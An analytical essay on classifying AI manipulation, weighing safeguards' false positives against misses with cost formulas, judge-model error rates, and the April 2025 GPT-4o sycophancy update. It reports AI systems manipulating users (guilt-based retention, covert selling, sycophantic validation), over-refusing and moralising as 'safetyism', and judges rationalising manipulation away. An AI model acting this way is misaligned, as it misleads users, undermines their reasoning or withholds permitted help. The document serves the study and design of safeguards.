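# Which misclassifications of manipulation are costliest for AI safeguards

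## What counts as misclassifying manipulation?

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can weigh, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. People manipulate one another with flattery, guilt trips, misdirection and other tactics, and AI systems can do some of this too. A chatbot or a recommender system (software that picks the posts, videos or products a person sees) can change what its users believe and do, sometimes because a company wants the change and sometimes as an unplanned by-product of training. Developers and regulators have introduced safeguards, including filters that screen a chatbot's replies, tests before release and legal bans.

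A safeguard can fail by letting manipulation through or by blocking persuasion that would have helped someone, such as a correction of a false belief or a blunt push to quit smoking. Which failure does more harm depends on the consequences. But nobody can count either kind of failure without first knowing which cases are manipulation, and there is no agreement on that.

### Three accounts of manipulation

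The most influential account in writing on technology treats manipulation as hidden influence. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) hold that a manipulator steers someone's decision without that person's awareness and intends the steering to stay hidden. Once the target knows about the attempt, they can take it into account, and the decision remains their own.

The philosopher Robert Noggle defines manipulation in terms of the state of mind that the influence produces. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes his early view that manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms for such states. Under these norms, a belief should be true, an emotion should fit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. His newer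 "Mistake Account" also covers nagging and emotional blackmail, which he thinks work by getting people to act against their own better judgement.

Michael Klenk explains manipulation in terms of carelessness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Klenk's manipulator influences someone without caring whether the method used reveals any reasons to do, think or feel what the manipulator wants. The manipulator need not intend to mislead anyone.

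Some of these accounts apply to software more easily than others. Susser and colleagues require that someone intend the hiding, and Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes Noggle's manipulator as an agent who acts intentionally. Whether a language model intends anything is disputed. Klenk's account is easier to apply because the carelessness can be the company's. A firm that trains a chatbot to keep people talking may not care whether the chatbot gives them any reason to stay.

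### Four axes for AI systems

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined manipulation that an AI system's designers did not intend. They sorted existing definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to change people if doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. Researchers can check for this with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes represent the system's decisions, the relevant features of the world and the quantity that training maximises. The incentive exists if a path runs from the decisions to the reward through the user's state of mind. For example, a recommender that maximises clicks over many months gains from users whose tastes have become easier to satisfy. Nobody becomes addicted in a single step, so a system that optimises over many steps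 has more room to change a person gradually. But the system may never exploit the incentive if it has too little data or training.

Intent is meant to identify the systems that reliably exploit it. For Carroll and colleagues, a system has intent when an observer can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about machine minds. One test they discuss is to change what the behaviour achieves and see whether the behaviour changes too. Another, which Hal Ashton adapted from criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. The foresight condition is hard to check because researchers cannot yet read a language model's picture of the world from its internal numbers with any confidence.

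Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking them is an unreliable way to measure it, because people can be wrong about how a system works, and some will agree that it influenced them merely because a researcher raised the possibility. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of harm on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not happened. Measuring harm this way requires estimating how well off she would have been without the action.

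### Four criteria for judging a case

Someone who builds or audits a safeguard needs a test to apply to an actual system or reply. The candidate criteria are effect, incentive, intent and technique.

Under the effect criterion, influence counts as manipulation because of what it does to people's beliefs, choices or welfare. The criterion has two versions, which are easily confused but give very different results. In the broad version, any significant change in a person is manipulation. Some researchers have proposed roughly this because it avoids arguments about values. But under this version, a program that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises is manipulative, since its whole purpose is to change what the pupil believes about maths. So is a news feed that keeps its readers informed. People also change without any help from software, so the broad version makes it difficult to distinguish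 the system's effects from those of ordinary life.

The narrow version counts only harmful change. It no longer counts the maths program as manipulation, but it brings back the argument about values that the broad version was meant to avoid, because someone has to decide which changes are harmful, and compared with what. Carroll and colleagues raise this problem for recommender systems, where a comparison with the user's life without the recommender could mean a feed in date order, a competitor's product, or no platform at all. It is also unclear how to judge a recommender if the user would have grown more polarised anyway. In practice, harm often becomes visible only after a safeguard has had to classify the behaviour.

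The incentive criterion tests whether a system's training or business objective rewards changing people. Its main advantage is that an auditor can apply it before anyone has used the system. However, it flags systems that never act on the incentive, and it again flags the maths program. It also misses manipulation that a language model has learned by imitation, for instance from novels in its training data.

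A system meets the intent criterion if it selects its behaviour because of how that behaviour will change the person, so the criterion excludes accidents. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that is still trying out actions more or less at random and takes a covert and harmful one by chance. It seems wrong to call that manipulation if the system does not keep doing it. The criterion alone cannot separate a manipulator from a good teacher, who also picks words for their effect on the listener.

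That leaves technique, meaning the visible features of a reply, such as an appeal to guilt or a false claim that time is running out. Most text classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) measure technique because doing so requires no knowledge of how the model was trained or what the user did next. However, the same features appear in decent persuasion. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may tell a smoker nothing new, yet few people would call them clearly manipulative. A reply can also mislead without a single suspicious phrase. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can list real recent crashes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) found experimentally that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds or behaviour.

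Covertness tends to matter in choosing a definition of manipulation rather than as a separate test of this kind, because the text of a reply or a training objective seldom shows what a person fails to notice.

### The two errors

Once a case has a correct classification, a safeguard's decision about it falls into one of four cells.

| | The influence is manipulation | The influence is legitimate persuasion |
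|---|---|---|
| **The safeguard stops, alters or labels it** | Correct intervention | Wrongly blocked persuasion (false positive) |
| **The safeguard lets it through** | Missed manipulation (false negative) | Correct permission |

Anyone with the logs can fill in the rows, which record what the safeguard did, but the columns depend on an account of what manipulation is.

Two examples from Susser and colleagues show that whether a filter has misclassified a case depends on how manipulation is defined. Both involve a woman who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In the first, her friends parade the finest martinis in front of her until she gives in. In the second, she has planned an evening of drinking that she agrees is a bad idea, and friends who know she worries about her weight post articles on the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She reads the articles, suspects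 nothing and stays sober. Susser and colleagues count the articles as manipulation because the friends hid what they were doing, but not the parade, because she could see how her friends were trying to influence her. A faulty-mental-state account reverses both verdicts, because the parade gives her a desire she has no good reason to act on, while the articles leave her with true beliefs and a sensible decision. A filter that allowed the parade and blocked the articles would therefore make no mistakes by the hidden-influence account and two by the faulty-mental-state account.

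Caution has its own risk while philosophers debate what counts as manipulation, because an assistant can also influence people too little. Marcia Baron, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, treats manipulativeness as the vice of going too far in trying to influence others. She also identifies the opposite vice, that of holding back helpful advice or failing to stop a drunk friend from driving home, and an assistant that never tries to change anyone's mind has this vice.

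### A working definition

Manipulation here means influence that works by bypassing or subverting a person's reasoning. Legitimate persuasion means influence that a person can scrutinise and would accept on reflection, including open attempts to motivate or correct them.

A reasonable person could choose a different definition. Unlike Susser and colleagues' definition, this one does not require the influence to be hidden, so an open guilt trip can qualify. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) recommend covertness as one of the marks of manipulative AI, but concede that it fails as a proxy in the case of guilt trips. The definition also does not require harm, because people can be manipulated for their own good, and most philosophers think that such manipulation can still be wrong. Finally, it does not require that anybody intended the influence, which matters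 a great deal for systems whose behavior comes from training.

The phrase "bypassing reason" is known to cover too little or too much, depending on how it is read. Taken literally, it covers little beyond hypnosis and subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, and it leaves out guilt trips because the target is still thinking. If it means any influence that is not strictly rational, it includes appeals to the Golden Rule and dressing well for a job interview. The word "subverting" and the test of acceptance on reflection are meant to set a standard between these two readings. Applying that standard still takes judgment, and two careful reviewers can disagree about whether a given smoker would, on reflection, accept a given scare tactic.

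Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is a cluster concept, with clear cases at one end, clear non-cases at the other and no sharp boundary between them. If he is right, some borderline cases can be classified either way without error, so error rates are most meaningful when measured on cases where rival accounts of manipulation agree.

### Five cases

The table shows how the criteria differ on five hypothetical systems. "Yes" means the system counts as manipulative under that column's criterion. The last column applies the working definition.

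| Case | Effect: any change | Effect: harmful change | Incentive | Intent | Technique | Working definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A companion app that learned from retention training to make users feel guilty for leaving | Yes | Yes, if staying leaves users worse off | Yes | Probably | Yes | Manipulation |
| A stop-smoking coach that uses fear appeals at the user's request | Yes | No | Yes, if its reward depends on users quitting | Yes | Yes | Legitimate persuasion |
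| An assistant that argues a user out of a conspiracy belief with accurate evidence | Yes | No | Only if training rewards changed minds | Yes | No | Legitimate persuasion |
| A shopping assistant with a covert sales goal that persuades nobody | No | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on the wording | Attempted manipulation |
| An assistant whose summaries lean one way though nobody wanted that | Yes, if readers' views shift | Disputed | No | No | No | Borderline |

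The companion app is easy to classify, though intent is only probable. Retention training rewards whatever keeps users in the conversation, and guilt evidently did. To establish intent, a tester would check whether the app stops using guilt on users it doesn't affect.

The coach looks manipulative by almost every test, because it sets out to change the user, may earn reward for succeeding, and frightens people. Only the version of the definition that requires harmful change clearly excludes it. The coaching is legitimate because the user asked for it, and Carroll and colleagues allow that people can meaningfully consent to this kind of influence. Openness about the purpose also matters. Susser and colleagues give the example of the pictures on cigarette packets. Smokers understand roughly why the pictures are there, so nothing is hidden. If it emerged that the alcohol lobby had paid for the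 same pictures to drive smokers towards drink, the public would rightly feel manipulated.

The assistant that argues with a conspiracy believer is less likely to be misclassified, since a filter for manipulative phrasing should find none. It is at risk only from a safeguard that treats changing someone's mind, or trying to, as manipulation.

The shopping assistant raises a different difficulty, which is whether a failed attempt counts as manipulation. Susser and colleagues call manipulation a "success concept", so strictly speaking it doesn't. But they also describe manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A safeguard needs a similar concept because it usually has to act before anyone knows whether the attempt worked. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, reach a similar position by separating process harm, the attempt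 to undermine someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the person changes and is worse off for it. On their view, a failed attempt is still a process harm.

The leaning summaries are the hardest case to classify. Readers who do not know about the lean cannot scrutinise it, so this is not legitimate persuasion as defined above. But no one intended the lean, and it is arguable whether a one-sided selection of true facts subverts readers' reasoning or only informs it badly. The lean is also hard to detect, because each summary may look fair by itself and the pattern may show only across hundreds of them.

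### Where a safeguard can act

The incentive criterion applies most naturally in training, where developers can limit how far a system is able to affect people or penalise influence in its reward. Before release, they have time to measure a model's effects in studies with volunteers, and they can hold it back or restrict it. A live filter has to act before the user sees the reply, which leaves no time for such studies, so its classifications rest mostly on technique. Warning users what to watch for leaves the reply in place and makes the influence less covert, but doesn't remove it. Legal bans, audits and penalties generally come later, and the EU's AI Act ties its prohibition to actual or likely significant harm.

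## How do error rates and costs combine to show which mistake is worse?

One missed manipulation may do far more harm than one wrongly blocked piece of advice, but wrongly blocked advice can do more harm in total because it is much more common. Comparing the two errors therefore requires knowing how many times each occurs and how much harm it does each time.

### The expected cost of a reply

The counts depend on three rates. Prevalence, written π, is the share of replies that are in fact manipulative. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of manipulative replies that the safeguard lets through. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of legitimate replies that it stops, alters or labels. If C_miss is the cost of one missed manipulation and C_block the cost of one wrong block, then:

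Expected cost per reply = π × FNR × C_miss + (1 − π) × FPR × C_block

Suppose a filter misclassifies 10% of manipulative replies and 10% of legitimate ones, and that one reply in a hundred is manipulative. In 100,000 replies, it misses 100 manipulative ones and wrongly flags 9,900 legitimate ones. The misses do more harm in total only if each one is more than 99 times as harmful as a wrong flag.

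The formula assigns no cost to correct decisions. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) shows that this is harmless because the best decision depends only on how much more it costs to get a case wrong than to get it right. So C_miss is the harm that catching the reply would have avoided, which may be less than all the harm the reply does. If a person has to review every flag, the cost of the review is subtracted from C_miss and added to C_block.

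Measuring these costs from different starting points is an easy mistake to make. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) criticised a published cost table for bank loans that assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 to refusing one who would have defaulted. A bank that refuses a loan has the same amount of money either way, so the two costs should be equal. Elkan recommends measuring every outcome from the situation before the decision. The equivalent mistake for a chatbot safeguard would be to count a harm as a gain when it is prevented and as a loss when it is missed, which doubles the weight of manipulation.

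### When to flag a single reply

Now suppose a classifier gives a probability p that a particular reply is manipulative. Letting the reply through has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_block. Flagging is cheaper when the second is smaller than the first, which rearranges to:

Flag if p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

The threshold is 1 / (1 + r), where r is the cost ratio C_miss / C_block. If the two errors are equally bad, the safeguard should flag any reply that is more likely than not to be manipulative. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and at 99 times as bad it falls to 1%, so it can be right to flag a reply that is probably innocent.

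The threshold can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example, a credit card company gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent purchase and loses $20 by refusing an honest one. Approving a fraudulent purchase loses the whole amount, while approving an honest one earns 2% of it. The company should therefore refuse a $50 purchase when the chance of fraud exceeds about 23%, but a $1,000 purchase when it exceeds about 4%. Similarly, a safeguard should need less evidence to flag pressure to stop taking a medicine than pressure to watch a particular film.

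All this requires accurate probabilities, and Ling and Sheng point out that some classifiers pick the right category without producing them. Even accurate probabilities become wrong when the classifier is used where manipulation is more or less common. Elkan gives a correction, which assumes that manipulative replies look the same in both settings, as do legitimate ones. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of manipulative and legitimate replies gives a new reply a 90% chance of being manipulative, the odds are 9 to 1. If only 1% of replies in real use are manipulative, the corrected odds are 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8%.

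### What one error costs

Nobody has a price list for C_miss and C_block. It helps to split each into how badly the error affects one person, whether the person can undo the effect, how many people it reaches, and whether anyone notices. A crude way to combine them is:

Cost of one error = people affected × severity × (1 − chance that someone notices × share of the harm they can then undo)

In this example with invented numbers, two errors would be equally harmful if left alone. In the first, an assistant refuses to help someone quit smoking. Nine in ten users notice and recover 90% of what they lost by asking again or asking elsewhere, so on average 19% of the harm remains. In the second, an assistant covertly steers someone into a bad loan. One in ten users notices and can undo half the damage, so 95% remains. The missed manipulation does five times as much lasting harm, entirely because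 fewer users notice it and those who do can undo less of it.

But users can't always tell when something has been blocked. If an assistant quietly waters down its advice about smoking, the smoker sees no refusal to complain about, so the expected harm is much closer to the error's full severity. The number of people affected also doesn't always make misses the worse mistake. A sales pitch that slips past a filter may reach every customer of a shop, but a rule against fear appeals also denies them to every smoker who asks for one.

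A company that estimates costs from user complaints will probably set C_miss too low, because users complain about refusals, which they can see, but seldom about influence they don't notice.

C_block depends on what the safeguard does with a flag. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that leaves the chatbot's reply in place and shows a notice naming the type of pressure in it, which the user can dismiss to continue the chat. A mistaken notice presumably does less harm than a mistaken refusal. C_block is also an average over everything the safeguard wrongly flags. Much of that will be ordinary answers not meant to persuade anyone, but a small part may be advice that would have greatly improved someone's life.

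### Why most flags can be wrong

Precision is the share of flagged replies that really are manipulative. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives it from the same three rates:

Precision = π × (1 − FNR) / [π × (1 − FNR) + (1 − π) × FPR]

The numerator is the share of all replies that are manipulative and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are legitimate but flagged by mistake. When manipulation is rare, legitimate replies are so numerous that even a low false-positive rate can produce more wrong flags than correct ones.

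This happened with *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early dataset of human dialogue from film scripts in which one character may be manipulating another. To find candidates, Wang, Yang and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo over a large film corpus. They checked 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged and judged only 464 to be manipulative, a precision of 34%. On test data from the finished dataset, where more than two-thirds of the dialogues are manipulative, the model's precision was 79%. Differences in selection and labelling may explain some of the gap, but the higher share of manipulative dialogues would raise precision by itself.

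Three students labelled each of these dialogues, and they often disagreed. Their agreement score was 0.596, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Wang and colleagues tested models on the 899 dialogues that all three students had called non-manipulative. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 of them as manipulative, and Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, flagged 895. The models tended to mistake swearing and general nastiness for manipulation. These models are now old, and film characters are a poor guide to chatbots, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

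### A test with known labels

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested more recent models on replies whose correct labels they knew from the start. They were looking for "hidden intentions", their term for covert agendas in a model's output that can steer what users believe or do. They sorted these into ten categories:

- strategic vagueness
- false authority
- excessive caution, which they call "safetyism"
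- invented consensus
- unsafe code
- covert selling
- political slant
- flattery and selective agreement
- emotional manipulation
- disinformation and bias

The list is broader than manipulation as defined here, since insecure code doesn't necessarily subvert anyone's reasoning. Under "safetyism", it also counts refusing reasonable questions and moralising at users as covert influence, because they teach people what is acceptable to discuss. A safeguard that wrongly blocked too much could therefore add to the covert influence it was meant to detect.

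The researchers checked that the categories occur outside the laboratory by giving five prompts per category to three publicly available models, varying the models between categories. Every model produced at least one example, so the behaviours exist, but the test did not measure how common they are.

The main test used 4,000 prompts, 400 for each category. Half the replies openly displayed the hidden intention and half did not. Human annotators checked a tenth of the labels. The researchers first tried simple text classifiers. These often flagged harmless replies that merely shared words or style with manipulative ones, and they did badly when a familiar tactic appeared in a new context. The researchers then used large language models as judges. Some judges were given the category to look for. Others had only a general instruction to look for manipulation, which is closer to the position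 of an auditor who does not know what a new system might be doing.

| Judge | Told: FPR | Told: FNR | Untold: FPR | Untold: FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| o3 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

The judges performed fairly similarly when told what to look for, but made opposite kinds of errors when they weren't. OpenAI's o3 missed more than half of the hidden intentions, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 caught nearly all of them but also flagged two-thirds of the clean replies. GPT-5.4, the newest of the five, flagged fewer clean replies than GPT-4.1 but missed more hidden intentions. Extra reasoning did not reliably help. Srivastav and colleagues read the reasoning of another judge, QwQ-32B, and found that it frequently explained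 away manipulative replies as harmless.

Giving the GPT-4.1 judge all ten definitions at once lowered its false-negative rate from 0.20 to 0.09 but raised its false-positive rate from 0.19 to 0.29. This counted as an improvement on the half-and-half test data. Whether it would be an improvement in real use depends on how common manipulation is and how costly each kind of error is.

Performance is likely to be worse outside the test. Each case was a single reply, constructed for the test, with an obvious hidden intention, whereas real manipulation can be subtle and build up over a long conversation. However, the test may have overcounted false positives. Each reply carried only one label, so some apparent false positives may have been correct detections of a second category. The researchers don't think this explains all the false positives, and it cannot explain the misses.

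The test also leaves out the hardest legitimate cases. Its clean replies have no hidden intention, and they did not have to be persuasive. The false-positive rates therefore show little about how often these judges would flag a stop-smoking coach who uses fear at the user's request. The rates could be much higher for replies like that.

### One hundred thousand replies

Suppose a company uses the untold judges to screen 100,000 replies, of which 1,000 (1%) are manipulative and 99,000 are legitimate. The 1% is an assumption, chosen because most kinds of manipulation are plausibly rare in ordinary use.

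| Judge | Manipulation caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Better than doing nothing if the cost ratio exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 800 | 18,810 | 4.1% | 23.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 730 | 9,900 | 6.9% | 13.6 |
| o3 | 480 | 2,970 | 13.9% | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 980 | 65,340 | 1.5% | 66.7 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 600 | 3,960 | 13.2% | 6.6 |

The last column is the break-even cost ratio, which is the number of wrong flags for each manipulation caught. GPT-4.1 wrongly flags 18,810 replies to catch 800 cases, or about 23.5 for each catch. If a missed manipulation is less than 23.5 times as bad as a wrong flag, the company would do better to switch the judge off. At a ratio of 23.5, a safeguard should also flag any single reply with more than a 4.1% chance of being manipulative, which matches GPT-4.1's precision.

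A judge can be better than doing nothing and still be worse than another available judge. GPT-4.1 catches 320 more cases of manipulation than o3 but wrongly flags 15,840 more replies, or 49.5 for each extra catch. GPT-4.1 is therefore the better judge only if a missed case costs more than 49.5 times as much as a wrong flag. If a missed case costs 30 units and a wrong flag costs one, doing nothing costs 30,000 units, GPT-4.1 costs 24,810 and o3 costs 18,570. At that ratio, both judges are better than doing nothing, and o3 is the better of the two even though it misses more than half the manipulation.

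Although Srivastav and colleagues mention Mistral Medium 3 mainly for how much it misses, it does better than the other four judges, and better than doing nothing, when a miss is between about 8 and 46 times as bad as a wrong flag. With all ten definitions, GPT-4.1 catches 110 more cases but wrongly flags 9,900 more replies, so the definitions are worth including only if a miss is more than 90 times as bad as a wrong flag.

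Which error costs more in total depends on the model and on how many times worse a miss is than a wrong flag. With GPT-4.1, the 18,810 wrong flags cost more than the 200 misses unless each miss is at least about 94 times as bad. With o3, the 520 misses cost more than the 2,970 wrong flags once the ratio passes 5.7. Knowing which total is larger isn't enough to decide what to do, however. At a ratio of 50, GPT-4.1's wrong flags cost more than its misses, but the company is still much better off with it than with no safeguard.

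If only 0.1% of replies are manipulative, GPT-4.1 catches 80 cases and wrongly flags 18,981 replies, while o3 catches 48 and wrongly flags 2,997. Precision drops to 0.4% for GPT-4.1 and 1.6% for o3. GPT-4.1 is now better than doing nothing only if a missed case costs more than about 237 times as much as a false flag. For o3 that ratio is about 62, and GPT-4.1 beats o3 only above 499.5. These ratios are roughly ten times the earlier ones because, as Ling and Sheng note, prevalence and cost are interchangeable. Halving the prevalence of something rare has almost the same effect on the decision as halving the cost of missing it.

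Prevalence can also be far higher than 1%. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports emotional manipulation in an average of 37.4% of replies to users' farewells on five companion apps, and none on a sixth. If GPT-4.1's error rates were the same on those five apps, using it to flag manipulation would be better than doing nothing, even if a wrong flag were twice as bad as a miss.

### Results from other datasets

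The error rates in this example come from one study, so it matters whether other data give a similar picture. *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots instead of film characters, although language models wrote both sides of every conversation. The chatbot was told to use a manipulative tactic, to persuade, or simply to help, in settings that ranged from shopping to referendums. Seven human raters found manipulation in 84% of the conversations where it was told to manipulate, 75% where it was told to persuade and 10% where it was told to help.

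Some of that 75% may be legitimate persuasion that was mislabelled. The tactic raters reported most often in those conversations was gaslighting, at 56%, which the study defined as making people doubt their own judgement so that they rely more on the manipulator's advice. An assistant that shows someone why a conspiracy theory is false could fit that description. The raters also agreed much less about gaslighting than about whether a conversation was manipulative overall, with scores of 0.24 and 0.80 on the same measure. A detector trained on such labels would block good arguments, and the test would score those blocks as correct.

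Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best detector in the study, had a precision of 0.87 and caught 96% of cases when judging whether a conversation was manipulative in general. However, the ratings imply that about two-thirds of the conversations were manipulative, which would put its false-positive rate near 30%. At a prevalence of 1%, a detector with those rates would have a precision of about 3% and would need a cost ratio roughly estimated at 30 to be worth using, not far from GPT-4.1's 23.5. Contro and colleagues also expect false positives to far outnumber true ones in large-scale monitoring, and they conclude that the detectors are not ready for real use.

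Other researchers have tried to improve detection by having models analyse the speakers before giving a verdict. *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting* (2024) had a model summarise each speaker's intent before judging the dialogue. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) had models list how people behaved, infer their attitudes from that behaviour, and then name any manipulative techniques. On 220 dialogues from the reality show *Survivor*, this method raised GPT-4o's precision from 0.21 to 0.31 compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but cut the share of techniques it caught from 0.32 to 0.20. Khanna and colleagues present this as better detection overall, but someone who thinks misses are much worse than false alarms could reasonably prefer step-by-step reasoning.

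A narrower question may be more promising, since the judges did much better when they knew what to look for. *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?* (Deol, Contro and Brandão, 2025) focuses on covert sales tactics and on whether the user had asked for a product recommendation, using 630 generated conversations. A shop could run a detector like this without trying to recognise every form of manipulation, but the detector would miss any form that nobody had thought to define.

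*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) makes the more basic complaint that earlier work used simulated or debate-style settings instead of the everyday questions where covert manipulation is most likely to occur at scale. Its dataset covers 1,035 participants who sought practical advice from models, some with hidden harmful incentives and some with hidden prosocial ones. Studies like this may eventually provide better estimates of C_miss because they record what happened to people's beliefs as well as what the model wrote.

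### Choosing without knowing the costs

The cost ratio may be uncertain by a factor of four or more, but the calculation can still be useful. The decision usually depends only on whether the ratio is above or below a break-even point.

Suppose a company's reviewers can agree only that a missed manipulation is between 10 and 40 times as bad as a wrong flag. At a prevalence of 1%, Mistral Medium 3 is the best of the five judges throughout that range, so the reviewers don't need a more precise ratio to choose a judge. If their range were 20 to 100, the best judge would depend on the ratio, so it would be worth trying to narrow the range.

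Uncertainty about prevalence can affect the decision more than uncertainty about costs. At a prevalence of 0.1%, no judge in the table is worth using unless the cost ratio is above 60, so a company with a ratio between 10 and 40 does best to flag nothing. A tenfold error in prevalence therefore reverses the decision, while a fourfold disagreement about costs does not. A company would benefit from labeling a random sample of its own conversations to estimate prevalence before trying to refine its cost estimates.

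Another approach is to set a limit on one kind of error in advance and then reduce the other as far as possible. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) developed such limits, which they call "policy caps", for software that detects AI-written text, where a false positive might mean accusing an honest student. Each detector has its own scoring scale, so the same cut-off can produce different error rates on different products. A cap avoids this problem by limiting the error rate itself. One of the four detectors they tested kept false positives to 0.5% and still caught nearly all the AI-written text.

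Detecting manipulation is much harder. None of the untold judges that Srivastav and colleagues tested had a false-positive rate below 3%, so a 0.5% cap would rule out all of them. A 5% cap leaves o3 and Mistral Medium 3, and Mistral misses less manipulation. Every judge that meets a 10% cap on misses wrongly flags at least 44% of clean replies. The judges also gave only yes-or-no answers, so a company that wanted to meet a cap precisely would need a detector that produces a score with an adjustable cut-off.

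If a company tests its safeguard only on recipes and travel plans, the safeguard could meet a 1% cap on false positives while blocking half of all replies that urge someone to stop smoking. A separate cap for legitimate persuasion, measured on real examples, would be safer. Capping the rate also doesn't limit the number of replies wrongly flagged. Even at 0.5%, a service that sends 100 million legitimate replies a day would wrongly flag 500,000 of them.

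Setting a cap on false positives still involves a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is. At a prevalence of 1%, a company that sets a 5% cap, and so uses Mistral Medium 3 instead of GPT-5.4, has implicitly decided that catching one more manipulation is not worth 46 wrong flags. That may be the right decision, but the company should be aware that it is making it.

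## What harm follows when manipulation is missed?

Whether catching one more case of manipulation is worth 46 wrong flags depends on how much harm that case would have caused. Researchers have run controlled experiments on mild effects, such as staying in a chat a minute longer than planned, but the evidence for the worst reported effects, including delusions and suicides, is mostly chat logs, news reports and lawsuits.

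### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, none of which OpenAI had intended.

The likely cause was a change in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write replies like those that scored well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

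None of OpenAI's tests before the launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, whereas a sycophantic model can harm someone who has done nothing wrong. The automated behaviour tests generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided that their approval outweighed the testers' doubts.

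That last test could not have shown whether the model had become more helpful or only more flattering. Training had rewarded the model for winning users' approval, so users would probably have approved of it either way. To find out, OpenAI would have needed to measure something other than approval, such as whether people made worse decisions after taking the model's advice.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The flattering version was therefore available for up to five days in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

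The incentive criterion could have flagged the risk before training started, because rewarding approval also rewards telling people what they want to hear. But it would also have flagged every other use of thumbs-up data, which OpenAI says is often useful. The company could have used it to decide what to test for, but not whether to launch. Applying the technique criterion before release, by counting flattering replies across a large set of test conversations, would have been more decisive. OpenAI has since promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch. The model would probably have passed an intent test, since nobody at the company wanted the flattery and nobody has shown that the model chose it for its effect on users.

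### What sycophantic advice does

Withdrawing the update did not get rid of sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found it in 11 models, including a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. They gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The top-voted comment on each post said the poster was in the wrong, but on average the models said the poster was not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

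The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements describing behavior such as deceiving someone or acting irresponsibly. This figure counts only replies that explicitly took a side, which made up less than a quarter of a typical model's replies. Cheng and colleagues report that the overall pattern holds when they include the other replies.

They then ran two experiments on how such replies affect people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read an AI reply that said they were either in the right or in the wrong. Those who read the sycophantic reply rated themselves about two points higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been. They were also about one and a half points less willing to apologise or make amends.

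In the second experiment, which was closer to real use, 800 participants each discussed a quarrel from their own life with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The effects were in the same direction but smaller. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and half a point lower on willingness to repair the relationship.

Even these smaller effects are probably larger than the effect of sycophancy alone, because neither experiment had a neutral assistant for comparison. In the second experiment, the researchers told the other version of the model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". If a neutral assistant would have left people halfway between the two groups, sycophancy accounts for half a point of the difference in how right they felt, and the hostile assistant for the other half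 point.

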